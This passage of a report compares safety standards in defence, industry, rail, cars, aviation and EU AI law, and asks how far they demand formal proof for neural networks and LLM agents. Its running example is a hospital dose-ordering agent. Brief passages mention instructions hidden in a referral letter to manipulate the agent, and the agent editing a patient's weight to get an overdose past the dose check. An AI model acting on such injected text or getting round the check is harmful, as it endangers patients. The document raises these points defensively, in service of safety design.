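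The ministry nevertheless loosened the rule. A second issue in 1997 covered all safety-related software and dealt separately with different levels of criticality. Formal specification remained mandatory at the top two levels, while developers at lower levels could justify omitting some techniques, according to *Software Development and Verification to UK Defence Standard 00-56 with Formal Methods*, a page by Escher Technologies, which sells verification tools. In 2005 the ministry declared 00-55 obsolete and relied on a companion standard, 00-56, that set goals instead of prescribing methods. Hamilton (2005), in *A New Concept in Defence Safety Standards*, explains that this gave more flexibility, particularly for systems with off-the-shelf components. A supplier can rarely prove much about a component without its specification or source code.

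Goals were hard to apply without guidance. Jolliffe (2014), in *Re-Issuing Def Stan 00-55*, reports that attempts to write it had failed and that people kept downloading the obsolete standard, so the ministry decided to bring it back. The bulletin *Defence Standards 00-56, 00-55 and 00-27* (2015) from DE&S, the ministry's purchasing arm, summarises the new version. The supplier must define safety requirements, maintain them through the design, demonstrate that the software meets them, deal with unintended behaviour, and establish confidence in proportion to the risk. It can use open standards such as IEC 61508 to do this. The bulletin does not mention formal methods. The current issue of 00-55 is *Requirements for Safety of Programmable Elements (PE) in Defence Systems* (2021).

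### From hazard to technique in IEC 61508

IEC 61508 is the general international standard for electronic safety systems, such as a controller that closes a valve when the pressure gets too high. *Functional Safety*, a university course text (Lundteigen, 2026), explains that such systems used electrical relays until the 1980s, and that industry wanted a standard because many engineers distrusted software, whose logic was harder to see and whose faults could stay hidden for years. The first edition appeared in 1998 and the second in 2010. Four of the seven parts are mandatory for anyone claiming to comply, and the other three offer examples and guidance.

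The developer starts with a hazard, such as a vessel bursting, and estimates how severe the accident would be and how often it could happen. The company or its regulator decides what frequency is tolerable. The gap between the estimated and tolerable frequencies determines how reliable the safety function must be, which sets its safety integrity level (SIL). The standard measures reliability as a probability of failure on demand if the function is needed no more than once a year, and as dangerous failures per hour if it is needed more often.

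| Level | Failures on demand | Dangerous failures per hour | Formal proof of software |
|---|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | no recommendation |
| SIL 2 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | recommended |
| SIL 3 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | recommended |
| SIL 4 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ | highly recommended |

Suppose the pressure in a vessel rises dangerously once in ten years, and the operator will tolerate a burst once in 20,000 years. The shutdown function may then fail on 1 demand in 2,000, which is SIL 3. If a new control program makes the pressure rise dangerously once a year, the same tolerance allows only 1 failure in 20,000 demands, which is SIL 4. Formal proof then goes from recommended to highly recommended, even though the shutdown function is unchanged.

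IEC 61508 does not cover medical equipment built to separate standards, but the same arithmetic works for the hospital's dose program, which runs on every order. If the hospital tolerates one fatal overdose getting past the program in a thousand years, the permitted rate is about 1.1 × 10⁻⁷ per hour, or SIL 2. If 500 hospitals use the program, that rate allows one such death every two years. Limiting the total across all 500 to one in a thousand years would require a rate of about 2 × 10⁻¹⁰ per hour at each hospital, which is beyond SIL 4. The grade therefore depends on whether the analyst counts one installation or all of them.

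A developer can estimate how often a valve will stick from records of similar valves, but software doesn't wear out. For software, the standard therefore provides tables of techniques recommended for each SIL. A developer who leaves out a "highly recommended" technique should explain why in the safety plan and agree the reasons with the assessor, but this duty doesn't apply to techniques that are only "recommended". Formal proof isn't strictly compulsory at any level.

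Even at SIL 4, the tables leave developers some choice. They can specify software requirements with either formal methods or semi-formal ones, such as state diagrams. Formal proof has its own row in the verification table, so a developer who omits it at SIL 4 must justify the omission. The developer might argue, for instance, that exhaustive static analysis of a very small program gives equivalent assurance. How often developers use formal proof therefore depends on which justifications assessors accept.

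*The Use of Formal Methods*, a chapter on improving IEC 61508, criticises the tables because "formal methods" covers a whole class of techniques. An experienced engineer might prove that a design meets its requirements, a summer intern might do the same while learning the tool, and a company might generate its code from a diagram. All three could claim to have used formal methods, but none would have established that the finished software is good. The design may have changed since the proof, or the compiler may introduce an error. The chapter lists 26 tasks that mature tools can perform, from writing a formal specification to estimating a program's worst-case running time, and suggests that assessors ask which of them the developer has done. It also proposes replacing advice about methods with demands about the product, namely a rigorous demonstration at each step from requirements to design,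 source code and the code that runs.

That proposal would be much stricter than the present standard and would remove an oddity in how severity is linked to proof. Currently, a developer can satisfy a SIL 4 row by proving something unimportant, but gets no particular credit for proving the one property that prevents deaths in a SIL 1 system.

### Rail, cars and security

The European rail software standard, EN 50716, came out in 2023 and replaced EN 50128. EN 50128 favoured formal methods more than IEC 61508 does, since it highly recommended formal proof at SIL 3 as well as SIL 4. But it also listed approved combinations of techniques, which let a developer choose static analysis instead of proof. EN 50716 keeps the general approach of integrity levels and technique tables.

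Carmakers use ISO 26262, which grades hazards from A to D by how badly people could be hurt, how often the car is in a situation where the fault matters, and how easily the driver could avoid the accident. A steering failure at motorway speed scores the maximum on all three and gets a D. Even at that grade, ISO 26262 recommends formal verification of software units but doesn't highly recommend it, as it does semi-formal verification and static analysis. A car fault that could kill several people may therefore bring a weaker recommendation of proof than a comparable railway fault, so severity alone doesn't determine how much mathematics an industry expects. Aviation's software standard, DO-178C, has a supplement on formal methods, DO-333.

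Security evaluation comes closest to requiring proof. The Common Criteria, an international scheme for evaluating the security of IT products, has seven assurance levels. At the highest, EAL7, the developer must write a formal specification of the security functions and prove that the design corresponds to it. Evaluators examine and test the source code, but EAL7 does not require a proof that the code implements the design.

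A buyer or developer chooses the level rather than deriving it from a calculation of possible harm. Chapman describes a system that Praxis built for the top level of ITSEC, an earlier European scheme. The system issued the digital certificates that protect a family of smart cards against forgery. Only about 30% of the software, the part that enforced security, was in SPARK. The user interface was in ordinary C++, and the design treated everything coming from it as untrusted. ITSEC's top level required a programming language in which every statement has an unambiguous meaning. An English prompt for an LLM agent could not meet that requirement, but a checker for the agent's output could.

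### What the standards say about AI

In its table for software architecture design, IEC 61508 marks "artificial intelligence – fault correction" as "not recommended" at SIL 2 to 4 and makes no recommendation for or against it at SIL 1. The entry covers only AI that forecasts or corrects faults while a safety system is running, though people sometimes cite the standard as advising against AI in general above SIL 1. The accompanying description refers to rules derived from specifications, which suggests the expert systems of the 1990s more than neural networks. A developer can still use a technique marked "not recommended" by justifying it to the assessor.

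The entry doesn't cover an LLM that proposes actions outside the safety function, such as the hospital agent in front of its dose program. Strictly, it doesn't cover an LLM that makes the safety decision itself either, unless the LLM corrects faults. But the developer would still have to meet the rest of the standard, including its demands for a precise specification and systematic verification. Meeting those demands with a trained network is much harder than avoiding the AI entry. The IEC has been working on a third edition, but Lundteigen's text, revised in July 2026, still uses the 2010 edition.

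ISO/IEC TR 5469, a 2024 technical report on AI in safety systems, classifies each application by what the AI does and by how well existing methods can deal with the technology. Level A is for AI that runs inside a safety system, with separate grades for AI that can and cannot make decisions automatically. Level B is for AI that helps engineers develop the system. At Level C, the AI is outside the safety function but can affect it indirectly, and at Level D, engineers have separated it well enough to rule out any effect. Existing safety standards are sufficient for Class I technology. Class II needs additional methods that engineers can identify, and for Class III nobody has yet identified a sufficient set of methods.

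The hospital agent is at Level C if the dose program is the safety function. The agent cannot change the limit, but the more overdoses it proposes, the more often safety depends on the program. The program must therefore be independent of the agent. If the agent can also edit the patient's weight, it can get an overdose past the program. If the hospital removed the program and asked the LLM to decide whether each dose was safe, the LLM would be at Level A, and probably in Class III.

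*AI and Functional safety* (Myklebust, Lundteigen and Flehmig, 2024) describes the structure that TR 5469 suggests when AI has a role in the safety function. The AI's output passes through logic that restricts it to permitted values. A supervisor, either a person or a program, compares the output with a safe range and can switch control to a simple backup that doesn't use AI. At the hospital, the dose program would be the restricting logic and a pharmacist could be the backup. Designers can then apply ordinary safety methods, including proof, to the conventional parts.

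This works best where the backup has an obviously safe action to take. A controller can shut a valve and wait, but if a hospital refuses an order, a patient with sepsis may die because the antibiotic comes too late. Someone would have to analyse how long the pharmacist takes to respond and how often the system can safely call for help. A permitted range also catches only errors that push the output outside it. If the AI chooses the wrong drug at an acceptable dose, a supervisor that only checks doses will let the order through.

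Myklebust and colleagues expect AI to take part in a safety function only in rare cases. They note that existing safety standards don't cover the extra steps AI requires, such as preparing training data and watching for changes in the inputs after release. Flehmig's extension of the structure adds one component that monitors the AI and another that retrains it, both under a human supervisor. A retrained network must be verified again before it replaces the old one. At Darlington, the regulator dealt with a similar problem by forbidding all changes until the redesign.

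### Which documents bind a developer

TR 5469 is informative, so it contains no requirements. Its planned successor, ISO/IEC TS 22440, is meant to have separate parts for requirements, guidance and examples. It was still in preparation when Myklebust and colleagues described it in October 2024. A technical specification is not law, but a buyer can write it into a contract. It could also become the basis of a European standard that helps companies show compliance with EU legislation.

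ISO/IEC 24029-2, published in 2023, explains how to use formal methods on the neural network itself, including how to choose a method and describe the range of inputs. These methods can prove robustness properties, for instance that a network's classification stays the same for every input within a defined range around an image. The standard does not specify which products need such a proof, or how wide the range must be for a network to count as safe. A hospital could still cite it to show that it had used a recognised procedure. To apply the standard to the agent, the hospital would first need to define mathematically the range of patient notes to cover.

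The older standards are also voluntary in themselves. Defence Standard 00-55 binds a supplier through its contract with the ministry, and DE&S said in 2015 that older projects could continue under the issue they had agreed to. Railway authorities and buyers can require the rail standard in approvals and contracts. ISO 26262 gets much of its force from contracts between carmakers and suppliers, and from lawsuits, in which a court may treat it as evidence of good practice. A government can refuse to buy a security product that lacks a particular Common Criteria level. Regulators may accept compliance with IEC 61508 as evidence that a plant is safe, and Lundteigen points out that without convincing evidence a company can lose access to a market or have to stop operating.

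Myklebust and colleagues expect certification bodies to "require" technical reports and specifications as well as full standards, and recommend that developers select the parts that apply to their product. A supplier that wants a certificate for an AI safety component may therefore have to work through TR 5469, even though the report is only informative.

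## What aviation regulators require of neural networks

Aviation regulators set a numerical safety target for an aircraft's functions, but they don't assign a failure rate to its software. On a large airliner, a catastrophic failure may happen no more than about once in a billion flight hours. Each function's software gets a level from A to E, which determines how much development and verification work the manufacturer must do. Much of that work was designed for programs that engineers write line by line from requirements, so it fits neural networks badly. European and American authorities have spent several years drafting alternatives.

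### A target for the function, a process for the software

The billion-hour figure comes from old accident records. Large aircraft once had about one serious accident per million flight hours, and failures of onboard systems caused roughly a tenth of these accidents. Regulators wanted new designs to have no more than one such system-caused accident in 10 million hours. They assumed, somewhat arbitrarily, that an aircraft has about 100 ways to fail catastrophically, and allowed each to occur at most once in a billion hours. Less severe failures are allowed to happen more often. The last column below shows the number of objectives that software must meet under DO-178C, a 2011 standard that the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) and the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) both accept as a way to comply.

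| Worst effect of a failure | Permitted rate per flight hour | Software level | DO-178C objectives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | 10⁻⁹ | A | 71 |
| Hazardous | 10⁻⁷ | B | 69 |
| Major | 10⁻⁵ | C | 62 |
| Minor | 10⁻³ | D | 26 |

Engineers check the target by combining the failure rates of parts. Suppose two flight computers each break down once in 100,000 hours, independently. Both would break down during the same one-hour flight about once in 10 billion flights, well within the target. But if both computers run the same program, one mistake in it could disable them together. DO-178C provides no failure rate for such a mistake, and engineers can't assume that software built to Level A fails only once in a billion hours. No feasible amount of testing before release could confirm a rate that low. Like IEC 61508, the standard instead controls such mistakes by regulating how developers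 work.

At Level A, developers must trace every system requirement through two layers of software requirements to source code and tests, and trace every piece of code back to a requirement. As Zietsman explains in *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* (2026), code without a requirement counts as a defect even if it works. Tests must also show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself. If the hospital's software blocked an order when the dose was too high or the patient had an allergy, three tests would be enough: one with neither problem, one with only the high dose and one with only the allergy. Someone other than the developer must check 30 of the 71 objectives.

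None of this requires a mathematical proof. The formal methods supplement, DO-333, lets manufacturers use proof in place of some reviews and tests, but those that prefer testing can ignore it, even at Level A. Manufacturers that use proof must show that the method is sound, justify each assumption, and still run some tests on the actual hardware, which a proof about the code does not cover. Airbus had already replaced some unit tests with proofs for the A380, under the previous edition of the standard.

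### Why the process does not fit a neural network

The coverage rule doesn't work for neural networks. A network performs the same multiplications and additions on every input, so a single test case can achieve 100% coverage, according to *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* by Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer. Tracing a network's weights to requirements is even harder, because no requirement explains why a particular weight is 0.31 and not 0.29.

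The link between requirement and weight is missing even in a small network with fixed weights, which normally gives the same output for the same input. Zietsman attributes the problem to randomness, but that does not explain why the link is missing in such a network.

### Learning assurance

In its 2024 concept paper, *Guidance for Level 1 & 2 machine learning applications*, EASA proposes to fill the gap with "learning assurance", which means finding and correcting errors in the learning process and showing that the network performs well on new inputs. The paper isn't law, and EASA says it is not yet definitive guidance, but EASA can refer to the paper's objectives when negotiating the conditions for approving a particular product.

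Conventional development follows a V, down from requirements to code and back up through testing. For neural networks, EASA adds a second V, making a W. *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II* (Cima, Cluzeau and colleagues, 2024) describes the steps, which EASA worked out with Daedalean, a Swiss flight-software company. The developer collects and labels data that match the requirements, and chooses the types of network to try and the measures of success. After training, the developer evaluates one finished network on data kept aside. The developer then converts the network to run on the aircraft's computer and, because conversion can change the network's behaviour, checks its accuracy and timing again. An independent check of the data completes the process, and ordinary system tests follow.

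One objective asks for a quantified bound on how much worse the network might do on new inputs than in development. The simplest such bound from statistical learning theory, for n randomly chosen training examples and a confidence of 1 − δ, is:

true error rate ≤ training error rate + √((ln N + ln(1/δ)) / 2n)

Here N is the number of different networks that training could have produced. A network with k weights of 32 bits each has at most 2³²ᵏ versions, so ln N is about 22k. A network with 42,000 weights is tiny by current standards, but if it trains on 4 million examples, its true error rate could still be 34 percentage points above its training error rate at 95% confidence. Reducing the gap to one point would take 4.6 billion examples. For a language model with 10 billion 16-bit weights, a one-point gap would take more than 500 trillion examples. Researchers have derived tighter bounds,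 but EASA acknowledges that they are usually too loose for large networks. A separate test set gives a bound that doesn't depend on the network's size, but the developer needs about as many trials as for any other statistical claim.

EASA also expects robustness to small disturbances, such as sensor noise, and to abnormal conditions. Developers can provide evidence of this through tests, mathematical analysis or both. Bezzecchi and colleagues list several methods that EASA is exploring as acceptable evidence, including formal analysis of neural networks, monitors that run during flight and automatically generated tests. EASA's position on proof is therefore close to the one in DO-333, but the methods are less mature.

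EASA published a draft of the next version, Proposed Issue 03, on 3 June 2026. mefby's blog post on its opening chapters, *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), reports that EASA considers it impossible to verify every behaviour of a learning system. The developer is instead supposed to define an operational design domain, the set of conditions in which the system may operate, and show that the remaining uncertainty within it is under control. If that account is right, EASA has rejected complete proof as a general requirement for AI.

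### From guidance to rules

EASA published its formal proposal, NPA 2025-07, on 10 November 2025. EASA describes it as a set of detailed specifications for trustworthy AI, written in response to the EU AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems. The proposal is deliberately generic, and a second one, which EASA planned for 2026, would apply the framework to the rules of each branch of aviation, according to Aviación al Día's *EASA publishes its first regulatory proposal on artificial intelligence in aviation* (2025). EASA's plan for the work, *Artificial intelligence trustworthiness*, lists 17 regulations and regulatory frameworks to amend, from aircraft design to air traffic control. Until EASA amends them, manufacturers negotiate the conditions for their own products.

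The FAA started from individual products. Its 2024 roadmap, summarised by Bezzecchi and colleagues, sets out seven principles. Applicants should use existing methods unless these clearly don't work, begin with less critical functions, and gain experience where the risk is lower, such as on drones and cargo flights. When a new problem arises, the FAA uses an issue paper to agree with the applicant on what evidence will count. Collins Aerospace used this process for a small neural network that suggests a cruising altitude to the pilot. The company submitted the network's design, training data, intended operating conditions and test results, and the FAA approved an issue paper setting out how this evidence can show compliance. The network replaced a slower conventional algorithm, and the pilot could ignore its advice.

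Manufacturers and regulators have also been writing a joint standard since 2019, known as ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 in the United States. It is still a draft, and a first ballot in 2025 drew about 1,800 comments. SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025) gave June 2026 as the target for publication, but EUROCAE's *WG-114 Artificial Intelligence* now lists 31 December 2026, with supporting material to follow in mid-2027. The draft takes what SAE International and EUROCAE call a performance-based approach, which treats safety as meeting thresholds with an accepted amount of error, a weaker requirement than proof.

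### Language models, autonomy and the most critical functions

EASA's 2024 paper on machine learning does not cover large language models, although they are deep neural networks, because EASA classifies them as "hybrid AI", a category it reserved for later versions. Waller's November 2025 presentation, *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap*, still uses this classification, and NPA 2025-07 also leaves generative models for later. According to mefby, Proposed Issue 03 brings them into scope and cautiously allows ready-made models, with strict limits on how critical their tasks can be. The first edition of ED-324 covers only networks that learn from labelled examples and stop learning before use. Language models appear to fall outside it because developers train them largely on unlabelled text and then by reinforcement learning.

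These requirements do not prevent airlines from experimenting with language models. At one of EASA's AI events, Lufthansa Group described a language model that helps with troubleshooting. In a paper for a regulators' conference in September, EASA (2026) still listed language models among "emerging technologies".

EASA grades autonomy separately from severity. At Level 1 the AI informs or advises a person, at Level 2 it can act by itself under human oversight, and at Level 3 it works with little or no human intervention. The hospital agent would be at Level 1 if it drafted orders for a doctor to sign, at Level 2 if it placed orders while a doctor watched and could step in, and at Level 3 if it placed them on an unattended night shift. The 2024 paper and NPA 2025-07 cover only the first two levels. EASA (2026) said when it released Proposed Issue 03 for comment that the draft also explores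 Level 3, including operations with no human present.

The FAA's seven principles contain no such scale but distinguish between "learned" AI, which stays fixed after release, and "learning" AI, which continues to change. The FAA intends to approve only learned AI at first. An agent with frozen weights would presumably count as learned. But if it keeps notes from earlier cases and consults them, its behaviour changes even though its weights do not, so the distinction is less clear for agents than for the Collins network.

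For the most critical functions, regulators mostly exclude neural networks for now. Bezzecchi and colleagues quote EASA as initially accepting only applications without machine learning at Levels A or B. Even a network that is a small part of a larger system has to meet the full rigour of its assigned level. ED-324 cannot be used above Level C, and the Collins network was at Level D.

Proposed Issue 03 may relax this slightly. According to mefby, an AI system that makes flying safer overall could qualify for the next level down, but never where a failure would be catastrophic. This partly supports the argument that a system should only have to do better than people, though not for the functions people worry about most.

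Change control would also be difficult for an LLM agent. EASA's approach assumes a fixed network on an approved computer, and any change to the computer or the software around it requires an analysis of which evidence the developer must redo. An agent that depends on a supplier's servers may have to switch models at a few months' notice.

### A safety net around a collision-avoidance network

There is one way to get a complete guarantee from a neural network without understanding its weights. Airliners carry a system that warns pilots of a possible collision and tells them to climb or descend. Its successor, ACAS X, uses a table that engineers computed in advance from a mathematical model of aircraft encounters. The table scores every possible instruction for each situation, and the system issues the highest-scoring one. Even after heavy reduction, the table takes up at least 4 GiB, while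 a current flight management computer has about 0.5 GB of memory. Researchers therefore trained neural networks to reproduce the table in much less space.

A network that gets 99% of situations right could still send a pilot towards the other aircraft in the remaining 1%. The safety net deals with this by finding the network's errors in advance. The developer runs the network on every situation in the table and, wherever the two answers differ, adds the table's answer to a small list of exceptions. In flight, the system consults the list first and uses the network only if the situation isn't there. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (Christensen, Stefani and colleagues, 2026) tested this method on two simplified open-source versions of ACAS X.

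Let T(x) be the table's answer in situation x, N(x) the network's answer, and E the set of situations where they differ. The system's answer is then:

S(x) = T(x) if x is in E, and N(x) otherwise

If x is in E, the system returns the table's answer. If x is not in E, the network's answer equals the table's by the definition of E. So S(x) = T(x) for every x in the table. This is a proof by exhaustive checking, which works because the number of cases is finite. It would also hold for a very bad network, but E would be larger.

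| | Horizontal version | Vertical version |
|---|---|---|
| Number of networks | 40 | 9 |
| Situations checked | 2.15 million | 36.5 million |
| Network agrees with table | 99.65% | 97.77% |
| Exceptions stored (approximate) | 7,500 | 813,000 |
| Size of networks | 3.22 MiB | 1.44 MiB |
| Size of exception list | 1.54 MiB | 221.40 MiB |
| Training time on one workstation | 77 hours | 269 hours |

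Christensen and colleagues trained the networks on every situation and tested them on the same ones. Because the networks will never meet a new input, the developer can let them memorise as much as possible. Testing on the training data would normally be a serious mistake, since it can't show how a network handles new inputs. An ordinary processor produces an answer in 20 to 46 millionths of a second, which is fast enough for ACAS X because it updates its advice once a second.

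The saving in memory is less impressive than it looks, because Christensen and colleagues compare their totals of 4.76 and 222.83 MiB with the 4 GiB for ACAS X, and they warn that their versions are much simpler. The horizontal one assumes that both aircraft always fly at 200 feet per second, or about 118 knots, while the standard covers speeds up to 600 knots. A plain list with one byte for the best instruction in each situation would take only about 2 MiB for the horizontal version and 35 MiB for the vertical one, less than the safety net in each case. Better storage could shrink the vertical safety net to an estimated 20 MiB, but using half a byte per instruction would shrink the plain list to 17 MiB. The network could be more useful for the full ACAS Xu, the version for drones, where Christensen and colleagues estimate about 1.2 billion situations in each part of the table. They don't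 report how often a network would agree with a table of that size.

The guarantee also has gaps between the points of the table. Bearings in the horizontal version are nine degrees apart, and the system rounds each real encounter to the nearest point. The original design blended the scores of neighbouring points, so the two designs can give different advice between points. A 2021 version of the safety net avoided this by dividing the space into boxes and using verification tools to prove that the network agreed with the table throughout a box. That version covered only encounters at a single moment and with fixed speeds. Other researchers have proved selected properties of such networks without comparing them with the whole table.

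All these versions rely on the table being correct. If the model of encounters it is based on is wrong, the safety net will reproduce the error.

Christensen and colleagues argue that the design automatically satisfies several of EASA's objectives. For example, the required bound on errors for new inputs becomes exactly zero. In their abstract they write that EASA's guidelines require 100% correct outputs, but in the body they write that safety nets exceed EASA's requirements. The second description fits the objectives better, since a bound on errors would be pointless if EASA allowed none.

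Meeting the objectives wouldn't be enough for approval, however. Christensen and colleagues warn that a wrong instruction could be catastrophic, which would put the function at Level A, where EASA doesn't yet accept machine learning. There is a good case for making an exception for safety nets, because they have been tested on every input. Regulators are wary of networks at this level because nobody can be sure how they will behave on untested inputs.

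### Why free text does not fit

To build a safety net for the hospital agent, someone would have to list every possible patient record. With a vocabulary of 10,000 words, there are 10⁴⁰ possible ten-word notes. At the speed of the vertical collision-avoidance system, checking them all would take about 10²⁸ years. Most are nonsense, but the hospital couldn't safely leave out everything that looks wrong, because real notes contain typing errors and odd abbreviations.

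Rounding inputs to a grid is a reasonable approximation for aircraft, because two positions a few feet apart usually call for the same instruction. It doesn't work for hospital notes, because "penicillin allergy" and "no penicillin allergy" differ by one word and call for opposite decisions. Even if the hospital could list every note, it would still need the correct medical order for each one, whereas ACAS X had a trusted table before anyone trained a network.

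The hospital could use the method for a narrower task, such as choosing a dose for any combination of 500 drugs, 100 weights, 20 age bands and 10 levels of kidney function. That makes 10 million combinations, fewer than in the vertical system. But the hospital would first have to produce a trusted table of doses, and its servers have enough memory to store the table, so it would not need the network. The language model would still have to extract the weight and allergies from the notes, and the table would not guarantee that it did so correctly.

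## What AI law and other safety regulators ask of LLM agents

Some companies that sell verification tools tell customers that regulators want mathematical proof. *Formal Verification* (Geerlings, 2025), written for the software firm Dweve, describes a fictional meeting about an AI insulin pump that gave the right dose in 99.97% of 50 million tests. The regulator calculates that 7 million German patients taking four doses a day would face 8,400 dosing errors daily, and refuses approval. Geerlings also says that the EU's AI Act makes verification mandatory. *Prove It, Part 1* (Buliani, Chunawala and colleagues, 2026), which promotes Amazon's tools, similarly claims that an AI that is probably right most of the time will not satisfy a regulator.

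The insulin meeting is invented. The AI Act requirements that Geerlings lists, such as risk management, logging and human oversight, do not include proof. Buliani and colleagues warn of fines under US health privacy law and EU data protection law, but a company that violates those laws can be fined whether or not it has proved anything about its software.

The imaginary regulator is right to worry about 8,400 errors a day, but the problem is the size of the error rate. If the pump had passed all 50 million tests, its failure rate under the 3/p rule would be below about 1 in 17 million at 95% confidence, or fewer than two errors a day across Germany. A regulator might accept that, depending on how serious the errors were and how often patients make mistakes without the pump. Dweve offers verified limits on what its AI can do, much like the hospital's dose program, but it doesn't offer a proof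 that the AI always chooses correctly either.

Buliani and colleagues also make the more modest claim that a company that has verified its agent's limits can tell its regulator exactly what the agent can and cannot do. This is a good reason to offer a proof voluntarily, but whether one is required depends on the law.

### The risk that the AI Act accepts

The AI Act came into force in August 2024, and its most detailed safety requirements apply to systems it classifies as high-risk. The provider, usually the company that develops the system and puts it on the market, must run a risk management process for as long as the system is in use. According to the European Commission's *Article 9* page, the provider must identify known and reasonably foreseeable risks and reduce them until the remaining risk from each hazard, and from the system as a whole, "is judged to be acceptable".

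Article 9 also sets an order for reducing risks. The provider first eliminates or reduces them through design "in as far as technically feasible", then adds controls for the risks it can't eliminate, and finally gives users information and training. The hospital agent's provider could start by removing the agent's ability to edit a patient's weight. The dose program would be a control, and a warning to nurses about pounds and kilograms would be information.

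The provider must then test the system against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds" suited to its purpose. For example, the provider might decide that the agent must break the dose rule in fewer than 1 in 10,000 orders, and then run the 30,000 cases needed to show this. Fixing the threshold beforehand prevents the provider from choosing one that the results happen to meet. Legislators would have little reason to require probabilistic thresholds if they expected proof that the system never fails.

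The best argument that the Act sometimes requires proof rests on the words "technically feasible". Proving the three-line dose program correct is clearly feasible, so an authority could object if the provider left out the proof. But the Act requires the provider to reduce the risk, and the provider could reply that simple, thoroughly tested code reduces it just as well. Article 9 also covers only risks that the provider can reasonably mitigate or eliminate through design, development or technical information. An authority therefore has grounds to insist on a dose limit, but much weaker grounds to insist on a proof of it.

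According to the European Commission's *Article 15* page, high-risk systems must have an "appropriate level" of accuracy and robustness, maintained consistently throughout their life. The provider must state the system's level of accuracy in the instructions for use, but the Act doesn't set a minimum. The system must also be "as resilient as possible" to errors and faults, which the provider may achieve with backups or fail-safe plans, and it must resist attempts to manipulate it. For the hospital agent, such attempts would include instructions hidden in a referral letter.

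*Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) identifies legal shortcomings in these provisions. Under the Act, the Commission is supposed to encourage others to develop the benchmarks and methods for measuring accuracy and robustness. Until those exist, a provider and an authority have no agreed way to settle a disagreement about whether 99.9% is appropriate.

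Article 14, on human oversight, requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can supervise them effectively, override their output and stop them. This is probably the Act's hardest requirement to meet for an agent that works a night shift alone, because a pharmacist who reads the orders at eight in the morning can no longer stop one placed at two.

### When an agent counts as high-risk

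An AI system can be high-risk under the Act in two ways. It can be a product covered by certain EU safety laws, or a safety component of one, if the product needs an independent conformity assessment before sale. It can also be intended for a use listed in Annex III, such as a safety component in the supply of electricity, gas or water.

The hospital agent would probably qualify as a medical device. EU device law generally requires an independent assessment for software that informs or makes treatment decisions. According to Taylor Wessing, a law firm, such devices also come under the AI Act's high-risk rules, which was in some doubt until EU legislators agreed amendments in May 2026.

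The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) would make it difficult for a company to avoid this by selling the agent as a general office assistant. If a provider presents a system as suitable for almost anything and doesn't consistently exclude high-risk uses, the Commission would treat those uses as part of the system's purpose. A disclaimer in the terms of service isn't enough if the advertising suggests otherwise. If the hospital takes a general-purpose agent that is not high-risk and sets it to order drugs, the hospital can become the provider and take on all the provider's duties. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can give a final interpretation of the law.

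The dose program is not an AI system under the Act, because people wrote its rules and it infers nothing. The Act therefore regulates the language model, which is the hardest part of the system to prove correct, and treats the provable dose program as one of the controls around it. If the hospital replaced the dose program with a second language model that judged each order, that model would perform what the Act calls a safety function.

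For other products, much depends on the definition of a safety component. In draft guidance, the European Commission gives the example of AI that makes a household gas appliance more efficient. Efficiency isn't a safety function, but the AI still counts as a safety component if its failure could cause an explosion or carbon monoxide build-up. Legislators have since narrowed the definition used in that draft. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, explains that the provider must intend a safety function, and that systems meant solely for convenience, automation or efficiency don't have one. According to the law firm Cooley, such systems are exempt from the high-risk rules only if their failure poses no risk to health or safety, so the AI in the gas appliance might still be covered.

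The rules for infrastructure leave out some AI systems that could contribute to harm. The European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure* page lists an AI fire-alarm controller in a data centre as high-risk because it has a direct safety function. The Commission would not count a system that forecasts electricity grid imbalances every 15 minutes under human supervision. It accepts that bad forecasts could mislead operators and disrupt the supply, but considers the link to harm too indirect. It also excludes a system that warns the control room of a coming outage, because an operator decides what to do and other safeguards remain.

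By the same reasoning, an LLM agent that advises a grid operator would usually escape the high-risk rules, while one that disconnects lines by itself to prevent damage would probably be covered. The distinction is practical, but it assumes the operator can judge the advice. If operators follow the agent's recommendations 99 times in 100, a bad recommendation will nearly always have the same effect as an automatic command. The classification wouldn't change if the work were split between a forecasting agent and a switching agent, because the Commission's draft treats linked agents that together serve a high-risk purpose as one system.

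None of the high-risk requirements apply yet. The Omnibus postponed them from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III, such as the grid, and from August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices. Systems on the market before the relevant date are exempt until their design changes significantly, although those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 regardless. An agent sold in 2027 could therefore stay outside the rules for some time. How long will depend largely on whether replacing the language model counts as a significant change, since suppliers may retire a model little more than a year after its release.

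The Omnibus also moved machinery to a group of sectors that already included aviation. In these sectors, most of the AI Act's high-risk requirements don't apply directly, and the sector's own rules are supposed to include equivalent ones. According to Cooley, a factory robot controlled by an LLM agent will therefore have to meet safety requirements under machinery law that the Commission has yet to write.

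### What the standards add

Phrases such as "appropriate level" are too vague for an engineer to work from, so the Commission has asked the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC to write harmonised standards, which turn the Act's requirements into technical ones. Using them is voluntary, but if a provider follows one, authorities must assume that its system meets the legal requirements the standard covers. The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that this presumption of conformity shifts the burden of proof to the authorities, who have to show that the system does not comply. The presumption begins only after the Commission has reviewed the standard and cited it in the EU's Official Journal.

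"Proof" here has its legal meaning, and the effect is almost the opposite of a demand for mathematical certainty. If the hospital agent's provider follows a harmonised standard on risk management and keeps complete records, an official who still thinks the agent is too dangerous can't reject it just because nobody has proved it safe. The official needs evidence that it breaks the law. A provider can also comply without following the standard, but then it has to show compliance itself.

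The standards are late, which was one of the official reasons for postponing the rules. CEN and CENELEC missed deadlines in April and August 2025. *AI Act* (2025), a European Parliament briefing last updated in October 2026, reports that they had published one standard, on quality management, and were still developing the rest.

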